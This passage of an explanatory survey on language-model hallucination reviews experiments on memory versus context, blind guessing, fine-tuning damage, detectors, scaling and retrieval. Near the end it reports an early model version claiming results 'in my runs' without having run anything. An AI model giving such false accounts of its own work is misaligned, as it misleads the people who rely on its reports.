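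Kim and colleagues came close to this experiment. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people. Each document described three people, with two differently worded paragraphs about each. In some versions, they changed 1%, 5% or 10% of the details in the opening paragraph and left the later paragraph correct. They then gave the models passages with false details about people from the training data.

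Models trained without contradictions consistently followed the false passage, even when it conflicted with facts they had learned very well. Unfamiliarity with contradictions alone therefore did not make them revert to memory. Changing 1% of the details was enough to make the models favor memory over the passage by the end of training, so exposure to contradictions increased the error it should have reduced.

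The models also mostly followed the passage, even when their recall was confident, if some people appeared far more often than others but no document contained a contradiction. With both uneven frequencies and 1% contradictions, they relied on memory for the most frequent 5% of people and still followed the passage for the least frequent 5%. This reproduces the popularity pattern in a setting where the cause is known.

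Kim and colleagues explain this by what training rewards. If 1% of the details in opening paragraphs are wrong, copying them predicts the later paragraph correctly about 99% of the time. Recall becomes more accurate than copying once the model can recall the birthplace of someone who appears often in the training data more than about 99% of the time. Copying is still more accurate for someone who appears rarely, whose birthplace the model recalls 60% of the time.

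When every person appeared equally often in the training data, the models that learned to rely on memory became worse at answering from a passage. With 1% contradictions, they used the passage to answer only 31.5% of questions about new people correctly. The figure was 84.0% when some people appeared more often than others, apparently because the models still needed the passage to answer questions about rare people.

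The same account helps explain why chatbots differ from pretrained models. When the text conflicted with what Pythia 6.9B had learned, the model answered from memory 86.8% of the time before instruction tuning and 18.3% after. But Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training did not consistently raise or lower reliance on memory. On questions about capitals, it lowered reliance by 10 percentage points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 41 in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

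The separating experiment still needs a model trained on documents that maintain a contradiction throughout. In the documents that Kim and colleagues used, the later paragraph always returned to the usual fact, so ignoring a contradiction was the right response. A novel that makes London the capital of Poland would go on treating it as the capital, and training on such documents should teach a model to follow the contradiction.

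Longpre and colleagues similarly added altered passages to the fine-tuning data and treated the substituted answers as correct. The memorization ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also fell from 9.3% to 0.6% on news articles from a different dataset, which suggests that the model had learned a general rule about passages rather than just forgetting particular answers. This supports the extrapolation side's prediction that practice with contradictions helps. However, training on passages that contained the right answer also reduced reliance on memory, so the model may have needed evidence that passages are reliable more than it needed familiarity with false ones.

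## What models do with unfamiliar names and questions

When a user asks about a person who never existed, no training document contains the answer, and no well-known fact competes with it. The extrapolation explanation fits such cases best. But to be useful, it should predict what a network does with input unlike its training data, and measuring how much the input differs should help flag false answers.

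### How networks behave far from their data

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often drift towards one particular output as their inputs become less like the training data. It is the best output for a network that has to ignore its input:

$$f^*=\arg\min_{f}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer for training example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Kang and colleagues call $f^*$ the optimal constant solution. For a classifier with the usual loss, $f^*$ gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples. If a tenth of the training pictures show cars, $f^*$ gives "car" a probability of 10% whatever the picture shows.

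They tested this on eight datasets. To measure how far the test data were from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The better the classifier did, the closer the network's predictions usually were to the constant.

The cause seems to be how layers process their input. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training tunes the weights to the few directions in which the training data vary. An unfamiliar input lies largely outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases mostly determine the output. In the trained networks, the biases alone produced something close to the optimal constant.

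One exception to this pattern is a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs, which gave higher ages as Kang and colleagues added speckled noise. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the network applied a familiar cue to an unfamiliar input instead of predicting the average age.

The evidence for text is also thin. Only one dataset contained text (Amazon reviews), and of the unfamiliar reviews, the experimenters kept only those the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident about misclassified examples anyway.

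### Falling back on a blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found a similar fallback in language models, except that it reflects the fine-tuning examples the pretrained model did not know rather than all the training answers. During fine-tuning, a model can use its existing knowledge to answer familiar questions. For unfamiliar ones, the easiest way to reduce its loss is to learn a single "blind guess" that suits them all. The formula for this guess is the same as before, except that it averages over only the unfamiliar examples.

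To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For the first, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards 25% for each letter and the second towards 50% each for B and C. Only the unfamiliar training examples differed between the two models, so those examples must have shaped the guesses. When the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model learned to give that answer to unfamiliar questions.

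Reward models, which score other models' answers, behaved the same way. If all the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data were correct answers, they gave high scores to unfamiliar answers that were false.

Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by how badly the pretrained model answered a question, not by how little training text covered it. A question the model got confidently wrong, perhaps because a better-known fact interfered, would also count as unfamiliar. The experiments therefore show what a model does when it can't answer, whatever the reason.

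Blind guessing explains the form of many hallucinations. For example, a model asked for an unknown person's birthday may reply with a date. But a blind guess need not favour any particular date.

### People missing from the training data

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested this by training a small transformer on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had six facts, such as a university and an employer. They then tested the model on 16,000 invented people who were not in the training data. A model that defaulted to the optimal constant would assign each university a probability equal to its overall share of graduates. Early in training, the model did roughly that for everyone.

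Once it began to learn facts about particular people, it also became overconfident about strangers. Its loss on them rose above that of a model that knew only the overall shares. Suppose there are four equally common universities. Giving each a probability of 25% produces a loss of $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. A model that gives 70% to one of them and 10% to each of the others, with no idea which is right, has an average loss of

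$$-\tfrac14\ln 0.7-\tfrac34\ln 0.1\approx 1.82$$

The model therefore did not fall back fully on the constant. This may be because a new person's name resembles other names and the sentence around it is familiar, so the input is not very far from the data. The model was still less confident about new people than about those it had seen, so its output gave some warning.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model storing more people has to pack their names closer together, which would make strangers harder to tell from people it knows. They do not establish which people in the training data influence the answers about a stranger. Over-application predicts that those with the most similar names do.

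### What learning new facts does to old ones

Some researchers suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up, because it practices giving answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They sorted questions by how reliably the model could already answer them, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer when sampled repeatedly with ten different prompts.

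They then fine-tuned the model on facts from one category at a time. The table gives the percentage of separate test questions the model answered correctly, first when training stopped at its best point and then after 50 passes through the data.

| Facts used in fine-tuning | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
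| Always answered correctly | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After long training on unknown facts, the model failed on nearly half of the facts it had previously answered reliably. Most of the damage came late, because the model learned unknown facts slowly. Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple formula fitted the results well:

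$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the fine-tuning set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. When half the set is known and half unknown, accuracy is about 40.6% if the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% once it has learned both. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from fine-tuning, though by less.

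These results fit both the idea that models learn to guess and the idea that new facts interfere with old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. The researchers taught a small Qwen model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If practice at giving unsupported answers caused the harm, both kinds of name should cause it equally.

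They did not. With a million new facts, the blended names reduced accuracy on old facts by 39 percentage points, while the random identifiers never reduced it by more than 4. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues also made names in between by replacing one or two tokens of a blended name with random ones. The results for 10,000 facts were:

| Names of the new places | Internal similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts (points) |
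|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Blended, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Blended, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Blended | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The random identifiers all look alike, so the model might have learned to separate them from real places. The gradual rise in the table makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the rise by treating the model's memory as a table that links an internal vector for each place, $k$, to a vector for each country, $u$. Learning that new place $j$ is in country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ by

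$$\delta_y=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average country vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the similarity between the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names in similar ways. A random identifier has a much smaller effect on Milan.

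This is strong evidence for interpolation as over-application, at least for errors that fine-tuning causes, because the least familiar names did the least damage. Novelty still matters. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new people quickly erased facts about old ones, while further training on rare people from the original data did not. Facts seem to do harm when they are new to the model but share its representations of old ones.

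### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals inside Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that help determine whether the model guesses when it meets an unfamiliar name. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many signals, few of them active at once. In the smaller Gemma model, one signal responded to names the model could recall facts about, and another responded to names it couldn't. Both worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

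The second signal responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". Both are very close to famous names, so the model was not simply treating similar spellings alike. The signal also responded more often to 283 songs released after the model's training data ended.

To test whether the signals affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened them in the chat version of the model. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also make the model decline to answer about a famous player. Removing that signal made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" signal had a smaller effect, but it led the model to make up an answer to a previously declined question about Wilson Brown, an invented player.

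Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude. According to a review of the company's 2025 study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Claude declines to answer by default, and signals for known names switch off this refusal. Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie* reports that researchers made Claude confabulate about a fictional person, Michael Batkin, by strengthening the "known" signals and suppressing the refusal. The mechanism can also fail without interference, because a familiar name, such as that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, may switch off the refusal even when Claude lacks the fact the user wants.

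Together, these findings suggest how a chatbot comes to write the biography of a person who never existed:

1. Early attention heads combine the parts of the name "Wilson Brown" at its last token.
2. In the middle layers, the "unknown" signal normally responds. It weakens the heads that fetch stored facts, and the chatbot declines.
3. If the "known" signal responds by mistake, the refusal switches off and those heads look for facts about Wilson Brown, although there are none.
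4. The model still has to produce a next token, so it falls back on what usually follows in a player's biography, such as a plausible birthplace and team.

The last step combines results from different models, and nobody in these experiments traced an invented biography from start to finish. The artificial changes were also large, and in Gemma they were about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. The experiments show that a false "known" signal can cause a confabulation, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

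Both the question about the invented person and the biography given in answer were outside the support, which makes this the clearest case for extrapolation. But the missing facts explain only why the model cannot answer correctly. Whether it answers at all depends on the recognition signal, which can fail because parts of the name are familiar. If the model does answer, it draws the details from patterns in other people's biographies.

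### Can distance flag a false answer?

If hallucination is extrapolation, distance from the training data should predict it. Detectors can measure this distance using a model's internal state, or compare the model's answer with examples of good answers. Density-based detectors identify points with few known examples nearby, and embedding-based detectors measure the distance between the embeddings of two texts.

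Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tried to produce three kinds of hallucination in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In the first, "center-drift", a prompt with little context, such as "It is", should make the model drift towards generic words. In the second, "wrong-well convergence", the model settles on the wrong meaning of an ambiguous prompt, such as one about a bank. For the third, a coverage gap, Korun used prompts about subjects that were almost certainly not in the model's training data, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene". Korun used 15 prompts of each kind and repeated the experiment 20 times.

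Only the coverage gaps stood out. They led to words with longer input vectors than those for ambiguous prompts, and the difference was significant in 18 of the 20 runs. The vectors for the model's internal state were about 3% shorter for coverage gaps than for the other prompts. They were shorter in 19 runs, but significantly so in only three or four. This direction agrees with the shrinking signals that Kang and colleagues found in image networks. Center-drift and wrong-well convergence did not separate reliably on any measure.

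The more direct measure of distance, based on whether the internal state was near any cluster of normal states, did not reliably separate the three kinds. Even for the coverage gaps, the states were more than 99% similar to normal ones. The coverage-gap prompts also contained rare words, which alone could have produced the differences in vector length, and Korun did not check whether the generated text was false. GPT-2 is far smaller than current models, so this is a weak test of how they behave. Still, the results offer little support for the idea that a model leaves its normal range of internal states when it hallucinates.

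Distance separates true answers from false ones better when it is measured on the text of the answer, but only for some errors. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, measured how often a true answer was closer to its question than a false one was. On a standard test whose false answers ChatGPT had written on request, the true answer was closer in 88% to 97% of pairs. When the false answers came from a person with no expert knowledge, whom Marín asked to answer 212 questions from memory, the figure fell to between 69% and 78%, where chance is 50%.

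The false answers that were easiest to detect borrowed words from a neighbouring subject, such as describing gene editing in terms of protein folding. Answers that kept the usual template and changed only the details were detectable in only 57% of cases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, false answers were usually closer to the question than true ones. "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit a question about Australia's capital equally well, so closeness can't show which is right.

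Marín's human answers came from one person, and the method measures distance from a question rather than from training data. But it fails on familiar-looking errors, as we would expect if those errors came from over-application. Bodla, Bhatnagar and Yang (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, likewise argue that texts can have similar ordinary embeddings without agreeing factually. They trained a small network on labelled examples to learn a more useful measure, which improved detection in most of their tests.

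Detectors based on disagreement, such as semantic entropy, measure how much repeated answers to a question vary. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, collected 150 answers to each of 200 questions from ten open models, and kept only questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. False answers were more scattered than correct ones. Given 30 to 50 hand-labelled answers, a classifier could label the rest with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms) above 90%.

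That score can't be compared with the one for semantic entropy, because semantic entropy needs no labelled answers. The answers also scatter partly because false answers to a question can differ, while correct ones have to agree. More importantly, models gave scattered false answers to questions they could sometimes answer correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky, but answers can evidently disagree even when the training data contains some relevant information.

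These detectors can catch a blind guess if the model gives a different birthday each time. If the model favours one date, its error can be as stable as an error caused by well-known facts. Disagreement between answers therefore measures how unsure the model is. This is often more useful than distance, but it does not show why the model is unsure.

### Is the fallback itself interpolation?

A supporter of interpolation can point out that the fallback sits at the centre of the training answers. For a network that estimates a quantity by minimizing squared error, the optimal constant is the mean:

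$$f^*=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

This is a weighted average with every weight equal to $1/N$, so it lies in the convex hull of the training answers. Given an input far from its training data, a network trained on people aged 20, 30 and 70 would predict an age of 40, which is well within the range of ages it was trained on.

This is correct, but it explains nothing about classifiers. We can write each training answer as a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other. The convex hull of these lists contains every way of dividing probability among the classes, so every output is interpolation, including confident right answers and confident wrong ones. The convex hull of the inputs had the opposite problem, because nearly every new input fell outside it.

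A pure fallback and over-application differ in which training examples influence the answer. In a pure fallback, all examples count equally and the input makes no difference, whereas in over-application, examples that resemble the input count for more. An experiment could distinguish the two by changing the birthdays in the training data for people whose names resemble an invented person's, while keeping the overall mix of birthdays the same. If the model's answer about the invented person changed accordingly, the model would be over-applying what it had learned about similar names. If the answer stayed the same, the model would be relying on the overall mix.

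## What each explanation predicts as models grow

Developers have improved language models largely by adding parameters and training text. If most hallucinations come from gaps in coverage, this scaling should make hallucinations less common, although some facts will always be rare. If most come from applying learned associations where they don't hold, some errors could become more common. The number of false answers also depends on how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, which can change even if its knowledge does not.

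### Deriving the predictions

Coverage improves slowly because people write about some facts far more often than others. Suppose that the probability of the $r$-th most common fact is proportional to $r^{-a}$, with $a>1$. A sample of $N$ statements usually contains the facts with a probability above about $1/N$, which are roughly the $N^{1/a}$ most common ones. The remaining facts make up the missing mass:

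$$\text{missing mass}\;\propto\sum_{r>N^{1/a}} r^{-a}\;\propto\;N^{-(a-1)/a}$$

If $a=1.2$, the exponent is −1/6, so each halving of the missing mass takes 64 times as much text.

Larger models learn more of the facts that the training text contains but seldom repeats. In experiments, Gu and colleagues found that the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact fell somewhat faster than the model's size grew. By their exponents, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 to 19 times rarer. The coverage explanation therefore predicts that errors about rare facts will decline steadily but not disappear.

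Whether over-application predicts more or less hallucination as models grow depends on how well larger models tell similar subjects apart. In the weighted vote described earlier, the relative hallucination rate was about 50% when the popular fact was ten times as common as the rare one and statements about similar subjects had a weight of $s=0.1$. If a larger model is better at telling similar subjects apart, $s$ falls, and halving it lowers the rate to about a third. If a larger model merges them more, $s$ rises, and doubling it raises the rate to about two thirds.

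The effect of guessing is simpler to write down. Let $c$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly, and $h$ the share of the remaining questions to which it gives a false answer instead of abstaining. Then

$$\text{share of false answers}=h\,(1-c)$$

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and gives false answers to 30% of the rest. Its successor answers 60% correctly but gives false answers to 70% of the rest. Although the successor is correct more often, it gives false answers to 28% of all questions, up from 18%.

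### A forecast about rare facts

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters (a quintillion) to answer questions about rare facts as well as human annotators or a strong system trained for the task. They extended the trend in the BLOOM models' accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, which rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. They give a lower figure, a quadrillion, in their introduction, and the estimate varied with the models and questions used.

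The line fitted the data very well, but the data covered only about a 300-fold range of model sizes, and the forecast extended the line by a factor of almost six million.

No existing model has close to a quintillion parameters, yet recall of rare facts has improved a great deal. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro could recall about 60% of all the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages. The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references also implies that much smaller models would be enough. It predicts that a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters would do as well on preventing rural school dropout as a 70-billion-parameter model does on climate change. A score of 0.9 on the dropout topic would take about 33 trillion parameters, 30,000 times fewer than a quintillion.

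These tests differ from the one behind the forecast, and the figure of 33 trillion is itself an extrapolation. Still, the forecast was much too pessimistic about what language models in general would need. It applied to models trained as BLOOM was, with few passes through the training text. Kandpal and colleagues themselves suggested that more passes, or a training objective that emphasizes important facts, might help models remember more.

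The researchers also doubted that more text would solve the problem. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents, so five times as many documents about every fact would add only about seven points. New sources also tend to cover the same facts as old ones. When the researchers counted the relevant documents for each question in five training collections, the rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

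### How much a model can store

A shortage of storage space does not explain the size in the forecast. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how much they could recall. The limit was about two bits per parameter (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice) when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit when it repeated each fact 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This estimate is higher partly because it measures raw memorization, whereas the biography figures count only facts that a model can produce when asked.

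A birthday without a year takes $\log_2 365\approx 8.5$ bits to store. At two bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model could in principle hold about 16 billion birthdays, twice the number of people alive. This ignores the space needed for names and everything else the model must learn, but it shows that a quintillion parameters would be far more than needed to store the answers to a set of trivia questions.

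Getting a model to store a fact it has seen only a few times is harder. The drop from two bits to one with fewer repetitions suggests this, and so does Gu and colleagues' finding that a model may not store a rare fact even when it has room for it. Extra parameters therefore reduce errors partly by making rare facts worth learning. The simple picture of a gap in the data omits this effect.

### Larger models invent more when they run out of facts

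*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) studied what models do when they run out of facts. It used 95 questions, each with several right answers but none with more than 15, and prompted models to list 25. One prompt began a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have five. The clearest comparison is among the Pythia models, because their developers trained all eight sizes on the same data in the same way.

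The smallest Pythia models mostly filled the list by repeating themselves. Larger ones repeated themselves less and gave more correct answers, but also more false ones. OLMo and Llama 2 models showed the same trend, as did a single Pythia model during training. That model mainly repeated facts after two to four billion tokens, and later produced more correct answers and more hallucinations.

In another test, Ivgi and colleagues replaced the subjects of the questions with invented names, asking models to list, for example, manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura". The share of false answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and none of the models abstained.

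The design explains part of this result. At least ten places on each list had no correct answer, so a model that kept going had to repeat itself or make something up. The experiment shows that making a model larger can turn an obvious failure into a plausible one, since a reader will notice "blue" five times in a row but may not notice an invented manga title. It is not evidence that larger models are more often wrong when asked for a single fact.

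Better coverage explains the additional correct answers but not the additional false ones. A model can invent a manga title only if it has learned the patterns such titles follow, and larger models have learned more of them. This fits over-application in a broad sense, although nobody traced the invented titles to particular training examples.

Other results from the same experiments support a separate role for guessing. When models picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one, they repeated themselves less and hallucinated more. The weights were the same in both cases, so the models' knowledge was the same too. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also usually replaced repetition with hallucination. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because after tuning it often ended the list early or changed the subject, and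 so gave fewer answers of every kind.

### Does overshadowing get worse with size?

Zhang and colleagues found that larger models replaced rare facts with popular ones (overshadowing) more often, while most other results show larger models doing better on rare facts. The findings need not conflict, because overshadowing is only one kind of wrong answer.

Suppose a small model, asked about a rare fact, gives the right answer 10% of the time, the popular answer 20% of the time and something else 70% of the time. A larger model gives the right answer 40% of the time, the popular answer 40% and something else 20%. If both models always get the popular fact right when asked for it, the relative hallucination rate doubles from 20% to 40%, even though accuracy on the rare fact quadruples.

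The numbers are invented, but the pattern would match the Pythia experiments, in which one kind of failure replaced another. A popular fact can overshadow others only after the model has learned that fact well. To test this explanation, researchers could train one family of models on ordinary text, ask the same questions at each size, and record how often the models give the right answer, the popular wrong answer, or another answer.

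Longpre and colleagues' larger T5 models also relied more on memory, but most of the current chatbots that Jeripity Venkata tested did not follow this trend. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how strongly a model favors familiar answers, since post-training and prompt wording can have a larger effect.

### Accuracy and guessing in current models

Most tests of factual knowledge report only the share of correct answers, which hides the difference between a model that abstains and one that makes things up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that measures the two separately. It has difficult questions on business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, and models must answer them from memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version from the company that runs the test, reports three numbers:

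- Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the percentage of its remaining responses that are false, with partial answers and abstentions making up the rest.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives 30 false answers and abstains on 10 questions, so its hallucination rate is 30/40, or 75%, and its net score is 30. The second gives 6 false answers and abstains on 34, so its hallucination rate is 15% and its net score is 54. Their accuracy is the same, but the first gives five times as many false answers.

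Current models differ almost as widely. In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%). The other figures in the table are calculated from the published ones, with rounding.

| Percentage of questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
| False | 22 | 5 |
| Partial answer or abstention | 10 | 37 |
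| Hallucination rate | 69 | 11 |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Claude answered more questions correctly but gave more than four times as many false answers. About a quarter of its full answers were false, compared with about 7% of Gemini's. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

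The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model learns the answers to questions on which it used to abstain, its false answers make up a larger share of the responses that aren't correct, even if it gives no more of them than before. A rate of 69% therefore does not mean that Claude is wrong 69% of the time. The questions are also hard, so false answers should be less common in everyday use.

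Models have learned a lot since the test began. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By autumn 2026, the best score on the original version of the test was 44, according to Artificial Analysis. The highest accuracy rose from 57% to 67% between spring and autumn of that year.

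Small models can nevertheless have the lowest hallucination rates. In autumn 2026, the lowest rate on the original version was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. To score that low, it must have abstained or given only a partial answer on nearly every question it could not answer. The small Pythia models filled their lists with repetition because they had not learned to abstain, so size alone cannot explain the difference between them and MiniCPM5-1B.

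A newer version of a model can answer more questions correctly and also guess more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more false ones, and its net score was about the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 but also answered more often when it was uncertain.

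Scores from different testers are hard to compare. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a net score of 57, while Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 43 on the original version of the test. Fable's safeguards pass some questions to older models, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic also used only the public questions, but this probably matters little, because scores on the public and private questions differ by an average of 0.2 points in the current version.

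Other tests also show high accuracy and the effect of abstaining. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. On a test in 12 languages, built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, the same model had the lowest share of false answers (12.1%) because it often said it was unsure.

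None of these scores shows where a false answer came from, because a wrong date counts the same whether the model picked it blindly or used a better-known person's date. They do show that total error rates are poor evidence for either explanation, since a developer can change those rates by changing how often the model abstains.

A model can even state something false when its context contains the correct information. Anthropic describes a coding session in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that one game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had not run anything. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words described the passage as fabricated. Such translations can be wrong, and Anthropic was looking at transcripts it had already flagged as concerning. But a gap in training data could not explain this falsehood, because the session itself showed that the model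 had not run the game.

### Longer reasoning and search

Many current models can reason at length before answering, and users can often choose how much. Raising an already high setting makes little difference to recall. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67% at its second-highest setting and 68% at its highest. Artificial Analysis reported in spring 2026 that GPT-5.5 gained one point from a similar change. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at "high" and 43 at "xhigh". Differences this small could be due to chance, and these comparisons do not show how the models would do without reasoning.

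Reasoning helped much more in the earlier test on pairs of similar scientists. More reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate by about three quarters, although it did not help Gemini, which already made few errors. Reasoning probably helped more in that test because the questions often required models to combine facts they had already learned. It gives a model more chances to reject a familiar answer that does not fit, but it cannot supply a birthday the model never learned.

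All the AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified scores above come from models working without web search. They measure the knowledge stored in a model's parameters and its willingness to guess, so they don't show how often the same model gives false answers when it can look things up.

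## Which remedies each explanation recommends, and how they fare

If a model gives false answers because its training text lacked the facts, supplying the facts should fix most of them, and a tool that flags unfamiliar questions should catch many of the rest. If the model instead gives false answers because a better-known fact or pattern overrides the correct one, developers should weaken that association or make the model give more weight to the detail that rules it out. Trying a remedy is therefore a rough test of the explanation behind it, since the remedy can also work for other reasons.

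### Supplying the missing facts

The most direct way to fill a gap is to train a finished model on the missing facts, but this can damage what it already knows. After long fine-tuning on unknown facts, the model that Gekhman and colleagues studied failed on nearly half of the facts it had known well. Kaplan and colleagues found that this kind of damage comes mainly from new names that resemble old ones. Extra recordings did help Hansen and Wang's world model of a game, where the same rules apply from one scene to the next, but facts such as birthdays don't follow rules like that.

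Developers more often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial retrieval systems with a model working from memory. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three systems. They asked each system the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified three times, and gave the retrieval systems the same 1,000 documents, one collected for each question. Three models from different companies graded the answers, which were not labeled by system.

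For 18 questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions to see whether the systems would decline them. The last column of the table gives the percentage of the 54 attempts at these questions in which a system answered anyway.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Answered without a supporting document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 from memory | 29 | 55 | 16 | – |
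| OpenAI retrieval, also with GPT-5.4 | 95 | 2 | 3 | 22 |
| Gemini retrieval | 97 | 3 | 0.2 | 98 |
| CustomGPT.ai retrieval | 87 | 2 | 11 | 17 |

Retrieval cut GPT-5.4's wrong answers from 55% to 2%, a far larger effect than any other remedy here. But conditions were close to ideal, because the collection was small and nearly always contained the answer.

The researchers had told the Gemini system to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but it answered from memory in 53 of 54 such attempts and was wrong in 20 of them. They could not give CustomGPT.ai's system that instruction, because the product does not accept one with each question, yet it answered least often. By the published figures, it also declined about 10% of the questions that its documents could answer, compared with about 2% for OpenAI's system.

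Other tests also find that reading documents accurately and declining to answer when they lack the answer are separate abilities. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that all the models it tested often made up answers when the documents were insufficient. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 35 models and found that some read documents accurately but made up answers far more often than their reading scores would suggest. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 88.3% of questions about single documents when the input was very long, but made up answers to 30.4% of questions about things that did not exist. GLM-4.6's rate of made-up answers rose from 10.2% to 78.6% as the input grew longer.

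### Rare names and long answers

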